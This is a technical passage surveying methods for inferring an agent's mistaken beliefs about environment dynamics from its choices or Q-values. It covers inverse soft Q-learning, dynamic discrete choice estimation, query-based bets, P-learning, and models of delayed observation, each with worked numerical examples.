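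The choice of ρ can change the estimate. Suppose the walker above the target, who can release the ball or walk on, earns 5 for a hit in one task and 2.5 in another. In 100 decisions per task, the walker releases 98 times for the larger prize and 80 times for the smaller one. The log-odds are about 3.9 and 1.4, which imply believed chances of a hit of 0.78 and 0.55, so no single belief fits both records exactly. If ρ is very large, the Bellman equation holds almost exactly and the estimate is the maximum-likelihood value, 0.65. If ρ is very small, the Q-values are fitted to the recorded frequencies first and P is then fitted to those Q-values by least squares, which gives 0.73. This second estimate is worse because least squares puts the most weight on the log-odds of 3.9, which rests on only two decisions to walk on.

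Whether a value of ρ is large depends on the size of the record, since the first term of the cost grows with every recorded action and the second does not. Reddy and colleagues set ρ to 0.002 in one simulation and to 2 in another. One anonymous conference reviewer of their paper considered the penalty method simple but inefficient and unstable. Another thought it more honest to present the two terms as competing costs, since the Bellman errors are not guaranteed to reach zero.

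#### Continuous states

When states are continuous, as with positions and speeds, two of the sums become integrals that a computer cannot evaluate exactly. Reddy and colleagues replace the first, the sum of squared errors over all states, with a sum over only the state-action pairs that a random policy visits in the real environment. They avoid the second, the average over next states inside each error, by making the internal model deterministic, so that it predicts a single next state for each action in each state.

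Both shortcuts have drawbacks. In parts of the environment that the random policy rarely visits, the internal model barely constrains the Q-functions. A deterministic model also cannot represent degrees of confidence. It can represent the walker in the ball task as certain of a hit or certain of a miss, but not as believing that the chance of a hit is 0.8.

### The economists' routes to the same likelihood

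The economists' original method is the nested fixed point algorithm. To estimate beliefs, its outer loop proposes an internal model, and its inner loop solves the soft Bellman equation under that model for each task. The resulting policies give the likelihood of the demonstrations, which the outer loop adjusts the model to increase. Because the inner loop solves the Bellman equation for every proposed model, there is no ρ to choose.

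Most of the computation is in the inner loop. The simplest solver applies the Bellman equation repeatedly, and each sweep takes on the order of mn² operations for n states and m actions. The error shrinks only by a factor of γ per sweep, so with γ = 0.99 each additional correct digit takes about 230 sweeps. Rawat and Rust explain that the usual alternative, Newton's method, needs only a few steps, but each takes on the order of n³ operations. For a grid of 49 squares, one step takes roughly 118,000 operations, which is trivial. An object moving in a plane has two coordinates for position and two for velocity, and dividing each into 100 intervals gives 100 million states. One Newton step would take around 10²⁴ operations.

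The outer loop also needs the gradient of the likelihood with respect to the model's parameters. Oğuz and Bray (2026), in *Training Neural Networks Embedded in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, note that this adds one more fixed-point equation per parameter for every gradient step. A small change in one believed transition alters the current value of an action through every later occasion on which the agent expects to rely on that transition, and the extra equations add up these effects. Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), who present an early method for estimating rewards and dynamics together in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, prove that solving these equations by repeated substitution converges to a single solution.

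Economists have a shortcut for the inner loop, but it helps less when the agent's beliefs are the unknown. Hotz and Miller proposed estimating the choice probabilities directly from the recorded behaviour and inserting them into the Bellman equation, which makes the equation linear. If the transition probabilities P are known and the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the observer can solve the linear equations once, before searching for the weights. When P is unknown, the equations change with every candidate P, so the observer avoids repeated Newton steps but still has to solve a linear system each time.

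The other method from economics treats the Q-values as extra unknowns and imposes the Bellman equation as an exact constraint. Economists call this mathematical programming with equilibrium constraints. Only the final P and Q must satisfy the equation, so the optimiser doesn't have to solve the planning problem fully for every candidate P it tries. *Sensitivity Analysis for Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2024) credits Su and Judd with showing that this problem is equivalent to the nested one, so in principle the two methods give the same estimate.

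The resulting optimisation problem is very large. *Solving Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2018) gives one constraint for every pair of state and choice, or one for every state if the unknowns are state values instead of Q-values. With 49 states, 4 actions and 49 tasks, that makes 9,604 constraints in the first form and 2,401 in the second. *Equilibrium-Constrained Estimation of Recursive Logit Choice Models* (2025) adds that such programs are usually nonconvex and hard to solve to a global optimum, and that they tend to perform worse than the nested method as the number of states grows. Su and Judd had reported that the constrained method was much faster, which Rawat and Rust attribute to a slow solver in the nested method's inner loop. With Newton's method in that loop, the two take similar time, and the nested method is faster on test problems with large samples.

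Inverse soft Q-learning is a softened version of the constrained route. In economics, Luo and Sang (2022) use nearly the same formula in *Efficient Estimation of Structural Models via Sieves*, maximising the log-likelihood minus a multiple of the mean squared Bellman error. Softening the constraint removes the inner loop and allows neural networks to represent the Q-functions, which makes continuous states practical. However, the observer has to choose ρ, and the Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation only approximately. The exact routes seem preferable whenever the states are few enough to list. The likelihood can still have several local maxima, though, and neither the exact routes nor the penalty method is guaranteed to find the highest one.

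### Narrowing the candidates

When many internal models explain the demonstrations equally well, a better optimiser does not help. Reddy and colleagues narrow the choice in three ways. They collect demonstrations on several tasks, because a model unrelated to the agent's beliefs can fit the demonstrations from a single task. They also introduce what they call an action-intent prior, and for continuous problems they restrict the model to a family with few parameters.

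#### The action-intent prior

The action-intent prior assumes that the agent confuses its buttons but respects what is physically reachable. Someone might believe that the left button moves them down, but not that it carries them across the room. Formally,

P(s′ | s, a) = Σ P_real(s′ | s, b) · f(b | s, a),

where the sum runs over all actions b. The function f(b | s, a) gives the probability that an agent who presses a in state s intends what b really does. The observer has to know P_real and estimates f in place of P. In a world with 49 states and 4 actions, this reduces the number of free parameters from 9,408 to 588. It also rules out the uniform optimism that choices alone cannot reveal, because on a grid that optimism would require the agent to expect jumps to distant squares.

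The assumption is stronger than it may look. In the ball task, releasing the ball above the target actually hits with probability 0.1, and walking on from there never hits. Any mixture of the two hits with probability at most 0.1, so the prior excludes the belief that explains the walkers' behaviour, which is that a release there hits with probability 0.8. The prior suits confusion about controls, where the agent knows what can happen and is wrong only about which button does it, but not mistakes about the physics.

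A conference reviewer asked whether estimating f required the full method. One could instead solve each task under the real dynamics and tabulate which button the agent pressed whenever a given move was best. This should work if the agent is only wrong about which button makes which move, because it still thinks the same moves are available and so makes the same plan. It would fail for an agent that thinks no button moves left, since that agent would plan a different route.

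#### Families with few parameters

The third approach writes the internal model as a formula with a few unknown numbers, such as the strength of gravity or the power of an engine. Each number affects predictions in every state, so evidence from one part of the environment also applies to the rest, including places the agent never visits. If no setting of these numbers matches the agent's real belief, the method still returns the setting that fits best. For the Lunar Lander game, whose physics was available only as a program, Reddy and colleagues drew 100 random settings of seven physical parameters and estimated a probability for each.

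### Users with scrambled buttons

Simulations can check whether the method works, because the experimenter chooses the false belief and can compare it with the estimate. The first simulation uses a seven-by-seven grid. A simulated user can move one square up, down, left or right, and the moves have no randomness. The user receives a large bonus for reaching a target square, a large penalty for leaving the grid and a small bonus for getting closer to the target. Any of the 49 squares can be the target, which gives 49 possible tasks.

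Reddy and colleagues created two users with false beliefs about the buttons. They scrambled the actions globally for one user, whose mistakes about the buttons were the same in every square. The other user's actions were scrambled locally, so this user might expect left to move them down in the top half of the grid but right in the bottom half. Both users acted near-optimally under their false models and therefore badly in the real grid.

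The method received 1,000 demonstrations per task, for between 1 and 49 tasks. It stored the Q-functions and the internal model as tables and penalised the Bellman error at every state and action. Reddy and colleagues measured how often the estimated model predicted the same next square as the user's false model, and repeated the experiment with ten random seeds.

Accuracy rose with the number of tasks, as one would expect, because a single target mostly reveals which buttons the user presses to go one or two ways from each square, and the other directions need targets elsewhere. The globally scrambled user was much easier to decode than the locally scrambled one. The reason is less obvious, because a table has separate entries for each square, so data about a button on one square can't be used to estimate what the user believes it does on another. One possible reason is that a user whose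 confusion changes from place to place could get stuck in a small part of the grid and leave no record of the rest.

The action-intent prior improved accuracy for the globally scrambled user, but its effect varied for the locally scrambled user. Reddy and colleagues explain this by saying that the prior helps when the internal model is similar to the real dynamics. That explanation is incomplete, because both users believed only in moves that the real grid allows, so the prior excluded neither belief. The difficulty may lie in the optimisation instead.

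These results show that the method can find a false model when all its assumptions hold. They don't show how people choose, because the experimenters programmed the simulated users to choose near-optimally. One reviewer asked how such demonstrations could arise, since anyone who saw the left button move them down would soon stop believing that it moved them left. The simulated users never learned this because their beliefs were fixed. With 49 tasks, the method also had 49,000 demonstrations, far more than the 45 from each person in the Lunar Lander study.

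### A user who does not believe in inertia

The second simulation tests the shortcuts for continuous states, with a false belief modelled on the research about falling objects. A simulated user moves a point mass across a unit square to a target, using four arrow keys. The state consists of the position (x, y) and the velocity (v_x, v_y). In the horizontal direction the dynamics are

x′ = x + a₁v_x + b₁u and v_x′ = a₂v_x + b₂u,

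where u is +0.01 or −0.01 when the user presses a horizontal key and 0 otherwise. The vertical direction has the same form, with its own four coefficients. In the real dynamics a₁, a₂ and b₂ are 1 and b₁ is 0, so a key press changes the velocity, and the velocity persists until another press changes it. The user believes that a key press moves the mass directly and that velocity does not last, which corresponds to a₂ = 0, b₁ = 1 and b₂ = 0.

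This belief leads to failure because it makes the user brake too late and overshoot. Suppose the mass is moving right at 0.05 per step. The user expects it to travel another 0.05 and then stop by itself, but stopping it actually takes five presses of the left key, during which it travels 0.05 + 0.04 + 0.03 + 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.15, more than a seventh of the width of the square. As a result, the user's paths swung back and forth around the target, which has a radius of only 0.02, or ran out of the square.

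Reddy and colleagues used 49 targets with 1,000 demonstrations each. They represented the Q-functions with a neural network of 32 hidden units and penalised the Bellman error at states visited in 500 runs of a random policy. The method recovered the user's belief in both directions, with a₂ = 0, b₁ = 1 and b₂ = 0. It left a₁ at its real value of 1, which was consistent with the user's behaviour.

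So sampling the constraints and approximating the Q-functions did not prevent the method from finding the belief. But the test favoured the method in two ways. The candidate models included the user's exact belief, which nobody can guarantee for a real person. The method also restricted every coefficient to between 0 and 1, and every correct value was either 0 or 1, so an estimate that would otherwise overshoot the correct value stops exactly on it. Recovering the belief of a user who thinks that velocity fades by 30% per step would have been a harder test.

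### Combining choices with observed transitions

Benac and colleagues use some of the same ideas to estimate the real dynamics, such as how patients respond to treatments. Clinical records contain no outcomes for treatments that clinicians avoided. Their method, Bayesian inverse transition learning, partly fills this gap by assuming that clinicians had good reason to avoid them.

The method starts from the counts of observed transitions. For each state and action, these counts give a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to express uncertainty about probabilities that sum to one. The distribution is narrow where there are many observations and almost flat where there are none. The method then discards every transition kernel that violates the inequalities for near-optimal experts, which use a margin ε to separate the actions the expert took from the rest. The posterior is the original distribution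 restricted to the remaining kernels.

This posterior represents the analyst's uncertainty about the real dynamics, given the transitions and the assumption that the expert is competent. It does not represent the expert's beliefs or the expert's confidence in them. Benac, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2023) draw this contrast with Reddy and Golub, who set out to learn beliefs that may be wrong, in an earlier version of the work, *Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning for Offline Settings*.

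#### What happens when the expert is wrong

The difference matters in the ball task. Suppose an analyst applied the method to walkers who ignore inertia and mistook them for experts. These walkers never release early, so the record has no outcomes for an early release. Their releases above the target hit about 10% of the time. A hit earns 5, so releasing there is worth about 0.5, and walking on from one pace short is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Since the walkers always walk on, the method requires an early release to be worth less than 0.45. It therefore puts the chance of hitting with an early release below 0.09, when the real chance is 0.8.

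The result would not describe the walkers' beliefs either. They think that a release above the target hits with probability 0.8, but the recorded misses keep the estimate for that entry near 0.1. Recovering beliefs this way would require leaving out the transition counts and using only the restrictions from the choices, together with some prior. The posterior would then show the range of internal models that fit the behaviour, whereas inverse soft Q-learning returns a single model and doesn't indicate how many others fit equally well.

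#### How the method computes its estimates

Because random draws nearly always break the inequalities, Benac and colleagues use a sampler that moves through the space of kernels and bounces off the boundary where an inequality fails. It rejects 20% to 60% of its proposals. It is still slow, taking about four hours per data set on a grid world with 25 states.

They have a much faster procedure for finding a single best estimate. The conditions are hard to handle because the state values depend on the unknown kernel. Holding the values fixed at those from the previous estimate makes the conditions linear, and finding the kernel closest to the observed frequencies becomes a quadratic program that standard software solves reliably. The procedure recomputes the values and repeats, adding new conditions each time, until the estimate explains the expert's choices in every recorded state. On the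 same grid world, this took about a third of a second. A gradient method based on the work of Herman and colleagues, which maximises the likelihood of choices and transitions together, took about two minutes.

Benac and colleagues compared the methods in simulations. They planned with each estimated kernel and measured how often the resulting action was within ε of the best one under the real kernel ("near-optimal" in the table). They also measured the total distance between the estimated and real kernels. The table includes an estimate from transition counts alone.

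| | Counts alone | Gradient method | Fast estimate with conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world: near-optimal | 37% | 65% | 65% |
| Grid world: distance from real kernel | 141 | 138 | 137 |
| Random worlds: near-optimal | 43% | 54% | 76% |
| Random worlds: distance from real kernel | 111 | 111 | 102 |

The full posterior did even better than the fast estimate on the grid world, at 78%, and about as well in the random worlds, at 75%. Assuming competence clearly improved decisions, but it improved the kernel estimate much less. Compared with using counts alone, it reduced the distance from the true kernel by about 3% on the grid world and 8% in the random worlds, which agrees with the theoretical limits on what choices can reveal about a kernel.

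The third test used hospital records of patients with dangerously low blood pressure. Plans from the fast estimate matched the clinicians' choices in every state, compared with 56% for the gradient method. The conditions make such agreement nearly automatic, so it is weak evidence that the estimated responses to treatment are correct. A treatment that the clinicians never gave to patients in a certain condition provides a better comparison. The gradient method assigned all its probability to a single outcome, though it had no data on that treatment. The fast estimate spread its probability over several outcomes, with somewhat more on those in which the patient improved or stayed stable. Any method that maximises a likelihood without a strong prior can produce such false certainty, so observers trying to infer an agent's beliefs should also be wary of it.

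### Beyond seven parameters

Reddy and colleagues write that the main limitation of their 2018 paper is that the internal model is limited to seven parameters in continuous tasks, although their point-mass model has eight coefficients counting both directions. The Q-functions could be neural networks of any size. They write that a larger internal model would need a better way of choosing among candidate models than several tasks and the action-intent prior.

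Later work has far exceeded that number, but on an easier problem. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) estimates an expert's reward and internal model simultaneously, using neural networks for the dynamics. It does this in MuJoCo, a physics simulator for robot bodies with many joints. A prior constrains the large model by favouring dynamics that predict the recorded next states. The prior's weight, λ, reflects how accurate the observer thinks the expert's beliefs are. With a large λ, the estimate stays close to the real dynamics wherever there are data. Elsewhere it tends towards the worst case, which makes the resulting policies cautious and robust.

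Wei and colleagues aimed to learn robust policies, which they contrast with earlier attempts to understand human biases. Their prior is of little use for finding a seriously false belief, because it pulls the estimate towards the transitions that actually occurred. A small λ weakens that pull, but they warn that the observer can then confuse a high reward with an over-optimistic belief. Knowing the reward would remove that confusion.

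*Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2020) trains agents in advance across the whole range of possible parameters, so the observer can look up how an agent with given beliefs would act instead of solving its planning problem again for each candidate. This method recovered both the internal model and the reward of a simulated agent. *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (2023) drops the assumption that beliefs stay fixed. It considers people who know what a robot arm should do but are still learning how the arm responds, and estimates the rule by which their internal model changes with experience.

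None of these studies recovers a false internal model with many parameters in a continuous task from actions and a known reward alone. The obstacle seems to be a lack of information more than a lack of computing power. Each additional parameter is another way for two internal models to differ without affecting the recorded choices, and using a bigger neural network does not help distinguish them. For now, an observer who wants to identify a false belief in a continuous task has to start with a good guess about its form.

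## Recovering the model by querying an agent about many goals

Researchers who study people or animals have to work with the tasks their subjects actually perform. But when an artificial agent takes its goal as an input, the observer can choose the goals, including ones nobody would want for their own sake, and design each to resolve one uncertain entry in the agent's internal model. Richens and colleagues do this using only the agent's choices. Letcher and colleagues need far fewer goals, but they assume they can also read the agent's Q-values.

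### Bets on how often an outcome will occur

Suppose a robot takes the walker's place in the ball task, and it can fetch the ball after each drop and try again. The observer wants to know p, the robot's believed chance that a release above the target hits. The observer sets a goal that the robot can meet in either of two ways:

- begin by releasing the ball, then make ten more releases above the target and score at most k hits; or
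- begin by walking on, then make ten releases above the target and score more than k hits.

The opening action only reveals which bet the robot has taken. It does not count as an attempt or affect the odds.

A robot that plans well takes the bet it considers more likely to succeed, which is "more than k" when k is small and "at most k" when k is large. It switches at the median of the binomial distribution it expects the number of hits to follow. The table compares a robot that ignores inertia (p = 0.8) with one that models the dynamics correctly (p = 0.1).

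| k | Chance of at most k hits if p = 0.8 | Bet | Chance of at most k hits if p = 0.1 | Bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 0.001 | more than k | 0.35 | more than k |
| 1 | below 0.001 | more than k | 0.74 | at most k |
| 7 | 0.32 | more than k | above 0.999 | at most k |
| 8 | 0.62 | at most k | above 0.999 | at most k |

The robot with the false model switches at k = 8 and the other at k = 1. The observer needs to see only the first action in each query, not where any ball lands. Richens and colleagues estimate the agent's belief by dividing the switch point by the number of attempts, which gives 0.8 for the robot with the false model. (Their pseudocode first subtracts one half, which gives 0.75.) A switch at 8 out of 10 fits any belief between about 0.74 and 0.84. With 100 attempts, a switch at 80 would narrow this range to between 0.794 and 0.804.

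The observer can halve the range of k with each query instead of trying every value in turn, and so can find the switch point among 100 attempts in seven queries. Repeating this for every state, action and next state gives the whole kernel. With 10 states and 4 actions there are 400 entries, so this takes about 2,800 queries.

The method assumes that the agent can always get back to the state in question for its next attempt. In the theorem, this follows from requiring that every state be reachable from every other. To infer the agent's beliefs, an observer also needs the agent to believe that it can get back. If the robot thought that a missed ball would roll away for good, it would expect never to finish a series that included a miss. It would then keep betting on "more than k" up to k = 9, and the observer would overestimate p.

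### The regret condition and the error bound

Real agents plan imperfectly, so Richens and colleagues require only a minimum level of competence, which they call the regret condition. For every goal up to a certain depth, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. An agent with δ = 0 is optimal, while any behaviour meets the condition when δ = 1. The depth D is the number of sub-goals the agent has to complete in order. A bet on T attempts has depth 2T + 1, because the opening action is one sub-goal and each attempt adds two, which are reaching the state and taking the action, and then landing in the right kind of next state.

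Under this condition the theorem guarantees that the estimate p̂ of any transition probability p satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / [(D − 1)(1 − δ)] ) = √( p(1 − p) / [T(1 − δ)] ).

Just below the switch point k\*, the agent still bet on k\* or more hits, so P(X ≥ k\*) was at least 1 − δ times the chance of fewer hits. Rearranging gives P(X ≥ k\*) ≥ (1 − δ)/(2 − δ). The same argument at k\* itself gives the same lower bound for P(X ≤ k\*). By the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, the chance that a random quantity lies t or more standard deviations to one side of its mean is at most 1/(1 + t²). Together, these inequalities imply that k\* is at most 1/√(1 − δ) standard deviations from the mean Tp. The standard deviation is √(Tp(1 − p)), and dividing the distance between k\* and Tp by T gives the bound.

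The bound is loose in practice. For the robot with p = 0.8, 100 attempts and δ = 0.3, it allows an error of 0.048, but calculating the binomial probabilities shows that such a robot has to switch between 79 and 81, so the error is at most 0.01. For small δ and many attempts, Richens and colleagues prove that the error shrinks roughly as δ/√D plus a term in 1/D.

More attempts can make up for poor planning. An agent that reaches only a tenth of the achievable success rate (δ = 0.9) has the same guarantee over 1,000 attempts as a perfect agent has over 100. The probabilities of rare outcomes are harder to recover. If p is 0.01, the error for a perfect agent over 100 attempts is guaranteed only to be below about 0.01, which is as large as the probability itself. An observer who wants to know whether an agent believes a rare disaster can happen would need bets that run over many more attempts.

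The method needs goals that involve repeated trials. A second theorem of Richens and colleagues covers agents that are optimal only for goals decided by the very next state, and proves that their choices place no limit on any single transition probability. The agent's choice for such a goal shows only which action is most likely to lead to a given set of states. If all actions had the same effects, any choice would be optimal, whatever those effects were. A monetary bet on a single transition would reveal more, because the observer could vary the stakes until the agent was indifferent. A goal is either met or not, so it has no stakes, and the observer instead varies the number of hits required out of T.

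Batra found that the best actions do not fully determine the kernel when rewards depend only on the state and action. Choices alone can determine it here because these goals depend on where one particular action leads, as the more informative rewards r(s, a, s′) do.

### Solving for the kernel when Q-values are readable

Many artificial agents compute a Q-value for every action before choosing one, and someone with access to the program can read these values. Letcher and colleagues use them in a method they call P-learning, named after Q-learning. Q-learning is a standard way of training agents that adjusts Q-values until they satisfy the Bellman equation in a fixed environment. P-learning instead holds the Q-values fixed and adjusts the kernel.

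For a goal g, let M(s′, g) = r(s′, g) + γV(s′, g) be the continuation value of s′, meaning what the agent expects to gain from landing there. The Q-value of an action is the average of these continuation values over the next states the agent expects. With one row of M for each goal and one column for each state, the Bellman equation becomes

M P(s, a) = Q(s, a),

where P(s, a) is the column of next-state probabilities and Q(s, a) lists the action's Q-value for each goal. An observer who sees only choices faces unknown values multiplied by unknown probabilities. Here the observer can compute V from the Q-values and the policy, so P(s, a) is the only unknown and the equations are linear.

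When the states are few enough to list, P-learning starts from a guess P₀ and repeats

P_{k+1}(s, a) = P_k(s, a) − α Mᵀ [ M P_k(s, a) − Q(s, a) ].

The bracket contains the mismatch for each goal. Multiplying by Mᵀ spreads the correction over the next states in proportion to their continuation values. If the step size α is positive and below 2/σ², where σ is the largest singular value of M, the process converges to

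P_∞(s, a) = M⁺Q(s, a) + (I − M⁺M) P₀(s, a).

M⁺ is the pseudo-inverse, which generalises the inverse to matrices that don't have one. The first term is the part of the solution that the Q-values determine. The second is what remains of the initial guess, and it vanishes when the columns of M are linearly independent. P-learning therefore returns the best-fitting solution closest to the initial guess.

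#### An example with three states

Suppose an action can lead to any of three states, with continuation values 1, 0.5 and 0.2 for one goal, and the agent gives the action a Q-value of 0.51. The probabilities (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) and (0.26, 0.34, 0.40) both fit, since 0.2 + 0.25 + 0.06 = 0.51 and 0.26 + 0.17 + 0.08 = 0.51. The full set of solutions is a line along which the probability of reaching the second state ranges from 0 to 0.98, so the Q-value for one goal reveals almost nothing about that probability.

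A second goal, with continuation values 0.3, 1 and 0.4, has a Q-value of 0.68. The first candidate gives 0.06 + 0.5 + 0.12 = 0.68 and the second gives 0.578, so only the first matches. No other point on the line matches, because the two goals and the requirement that probabilities sum to one give three independent equations in three unknowns.

The example also shows two practical problems. First, the basic update does not keep the probabilities summing to one. Starting from a guess of one third each and using only the first goal, it ends at (0.289, 0.311, 0.325), which has the right Q-value but sums to 0.925. Letcher and colleagues suggest projecting every step back onto valid probabilities. Second, even with that correction, the process ends at the wrong candidate, (0.26, 0.34, 0.40) to two decimals, because it fits perfectly and is nearer to the starting guess. A perfect fit is therefore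 no evidence that the observer has found the agent's belief.

The other problem is that similar goals amplify errors in the Q-values. With the two goals above, an error of 0.01 in the second Q-value changes the inferred chance of the middle state by about 0.016. If the second goal had continuation values of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, almost the same as the first, the same error would change it by 0.27. The general error bound of Letcher and colleagues includes the size of M⁺, which grows when goals are nearly the same.

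### How many goals suffice

The number of goals needed depends on how many next states an action can have. In a deterministic environment with finitely many states, one goal is enough for almost every reward function. The Q-value of an action equals the continuation value of the one state it leads to, so the observer only has to find the state with that value. This fails if two states have the same value, such as two squares equally far from the exit in a maze where the only reward is at the exit. Adding random noise to the rewards breaks such ties, but it must be added before training because the agent has to learn Q-values for the noisy rewards.

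The Q-values need not be exact. If there are m actions and Δ is the smallest gap between the continuation values of any two states, the proof guarantees the correct kernel when the error in the Q-values is below Δ/[2(1 + γm)]. With four actions and γ = 0.99, this bound is about Δ/10. No method can guarantee the correct kernel once the error reaches Δ/2.

Letcher and colleagues call an environment N-local if every action has at most N possible next states. For almost every choice of rewards, N − 1 goals are enough to recover the model if the observer knows which next states are possible, and 2N − 1 are enough if not. In the three-state example, the observer knew the possible next states, so two goals were enough.

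In a fully stochastic environment, where any action might lead to any state, an observer can recover the transition kernel from the agent's Q-values for as many suitable goals as there are states, or one fewer if the observer also uses the fact that probabilities sum to one. With 10 states and 4 actions, Q-values for nine suitable goals determine all 360 dimensions of the kernel, whereas exact choice frequencies from nine tasks with state-based rewards leave 90 undetermined. This is because choice frequencies show only how the actions in a state compare with each other, while Q-values also show how the agent values one state against another.

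Continuous states are harder to cover. For deterministic dynamics and smooth, bell-shaped rewards, a large but finite number of goals can be enough to recover the model. For goals that give reward only within a fixed distance of a target, the proofs use targets that cover the whole state space.

#### One goal, many policies

Letcher and colleagues prove that when there are at least four states, Q-values for a single goal do not in general determine the model, even if the observer has them for every policy and every discount factor. Varying the policy or discount factor therefore cannot generally replace setting new goals.

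The counterexample uses a starting state and three states that the agent can never leave. Suppose these three give rewards of 0, 1 and 2 per step. One agent believes that a certain action always leads to the middle state. Another believes that it leads to each of the other two half the time. Both expect an average reward of 1 per step from then on. Changing the discount factor scales the values of all three states equally, and changing the policy has no effect once the agent is stuck, so the two agents have the same Q-values for every discount factor and policy. A similar pair of beliefs exists for any rewards of the three states. A second goal that rewards only the middle state would distinguish the two agents.

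### The agent's belief or the real dynamics

Whether these methods recover the agent's belief or the true dynamics depends on what the observer can assume about the agent. In the query method, the bound limits the estimate's distance from P_real if the agent meets the regret condition in the real environment, and its distance from P if the agent meets the condition only by the standards of its own model. The robot that ignores inertia bets on more than 7 hits out of 10, which it expects to achieve with probability 0.68 but would really achieve less than once in a million series. It fails the condition almost completely in the real environment but meets it perfectly under its own model, so the estimate of 0.8 is its belief. In P-learning, the result depends on the accuracy of the Q-values. If they are the true expected returns of the agent's policy and there are enough goals, the only solution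 is P_real. Almost any other set of Q-values still gives a single best-fitting kernel when there are at least as many goals as states. Letcher and colleagues suggest treating a kernel that satisfies the Bellman equation as a possible subjective belief of the agent, but if the Q-values are inaccurate, that kernel may not resemble P_real.

The recovered model might not be a belief in any useful sense. When there are exactly as many goals as states, the equations almost always have an exact solution, even for Q-values chosen at random, though the solution may include negative probabilities. Checking that the agent's Q-values come from one consistent model requires more goals than states. If no kernel satisfies all the equations, the remaining error measures the inconsistency.

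### What the experiments found

Richens and colleagues tested the query method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each agent learned a model from 500 to 10,000 random steps and planned with it, while the observer saw only its choices. They used a simpler bet between a run of successes and a run of failures. For example, the robot that ignores inertia would rather bet on one miss than on ten hits in a row, but would rather bet on ten hits in a row than on two misses in a row. These preferences put its p at about 0.79.

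All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to these agents, but the estimates were still fairly good. At a goal depth of 50, the average error against the real transition probabilities was 0.034 for the agents with the most training and 0.157 for those with the least. Raising the depth to 600 reduced these errors only to 0.031 and 0.155. This is probably because deeper goals give a more precise estimate of the agent's learned model, and at a depth of 50 most of the remaining error was already in that model. Comparing the estimates with the learned models would have tested this directly.

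Letcher and colleagues used a neural-network version of Q-learning to train agents in three versions of FourRooms, a small grid world with 68 open squares in four connected rooms. They then extracted kernels from the agents using P-learning or an equivalent calculation. They tested each kernel by planning with it for goals the agent had never trained on, such as reaching a square while avoiding others that end the episode.

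| FourRooms version | Effect of a move | Training goals | Result of planning with the extracted kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | always as chosen | 1 | optimal |
| Windy | as chosen half the time, otherwise turned 90° left or right | 4 | within about 1% of optimal |
| Teleporting | as chosen, except that four squares send the agent to a random square in the opposite room | 20 | within about 0.1% of optimal |

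The first two results match the theory. In the windy version, the solver was told that a move can end only on the same square or one of its four neighbours, so N was 5 and N − 1 goals were enough. The teleporting version needed fewer goals than the general guarantee, which requires about 68. This may be partly because even a teleporting square has only 16 possible destinations, which lowers the requirement to 31 goals for suitable rewards, and most other moves have only one destination.

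#### Accurate models from poor Q-values

Reacher is a simulated arm with two joints. The agent trained on only four goals, each a position for the fingertip, although the theory for continuous states would require infinitely many such goals. Its Q-values were inaccurate, with a normalised mean squared error of 0.57, but the extracted model's error was only 0.00012. Planning with that model gave nearly optimal results for new goals, including one that required the joints to turn at certain speeds, which no training goal had rewarded.

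Inaccurate Q-values can still give a good model because P-learning depends on how the Q-value of an action relates to the values of the state that follows, and that relation can be right even when the Q-values are wrong overall. Training encourages this by repeatedly adjusting each Q-value to match the one after it. The set-up may also have helped, since the extracted model was a neural network that predicted the current state plus a correction that started close to zero. In a physical system that changes little from one step to the next, such a model is nearly right before training. The planning results are therefore better evidence that the model is good than the low error is, because a model in which nothing moves would be useless for planning.

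In MountainCar, a weak car has to build up speed to climb a hill. One agent trained on four target positions and another on four target speeds. The two extracted models were about 42 times closer to each other, in squared error, than to the real dynamics. Letcher and colleagues take this as a sign that agents with very different goals can hold nearly the same model. But both extractions used the same kind of network with the same starting point, so the error the two models share could come from the extraction rather than the agents. An observer looking for false beliefs would have to rule this out before concluding that both agents were wrong about the car in the same way. The observer could check by running the extraction on exact Q-values and seeing whether the same error appears.

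The last experiment compared 42 network sizes in Reacher, with ten training runs for each. The rank correlation between an agent's average return on its training goals and the error of its extracted model was −0.98, so better agents almost always had more accurate models. This is consistent with agents failing because their models are wrong, but does not establish it. A network too small to learn the task may have Q-values that no single model can explain, and the model extracted from them would then reflect incomplete training more than any definite belief about how the arm moves.

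## Agents that act on delayed or partial observations: brain-controlled cursors and foraging animals

The methods described so far assume that the agent sees the current state before it acts, but often it cannot. What a monkey sees takes about a tenth of a second to affect its motor cortex, and a foraging animal can't tell by looking whether a closed box contains food. Such an agent uses its internal model to work out the current state from old or incomplete information. If the model is false, the agent misjudges both the current state and what its next action will do.

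Suppose someone moves a cursor along a line towards a target and sees the screen with a delay of three time steps. Each unit of command moves the cursor 2 mm, but the person believes the distance is 1 mm. In the latest image the cursor was 20 mm from the target, and the person has since issued three commands of 3 units each. The cursor has moved 18 mm and has 2 mm to go, but the person thinks it has moved 9 mm and has 11 mm to go. To finish in one step, the person issues 11 units, which moves the cursor 22 mm and takes it 20 mm past the target. Without the delay, the same false belief would have led to a command of 2 units and an overshoot of only 2 mm.

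A person who expects each unit to move the cursor g mm thinks that 20 − 9g mm remain, and so issues (20 − 9g)/g units. Setting this equal to the 11 units observed gives g = 1. An observer who ignored the delay would instead divide the 2 mm to go by 11 units, and wrongly conclude that the person expects 0.18 mm per unit. The observer can record the delayed image and the commands, but not where the person thought the cursor was, so they have to estimate that position together with the person's model.

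An agent could also skip the prediction and steer by the delayed image alone. *Dysmetria and Errors in Predictions* describes what happens when a hand reaches for a target this way. The controller is still pushing forward when the hand arrives, so the hand overshoots, and the correction then overshoots in the other direction. Fast, smooth movement is therefore some evidence that an animal predicts.

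### Testing for prediction with a brain-controlled cursor

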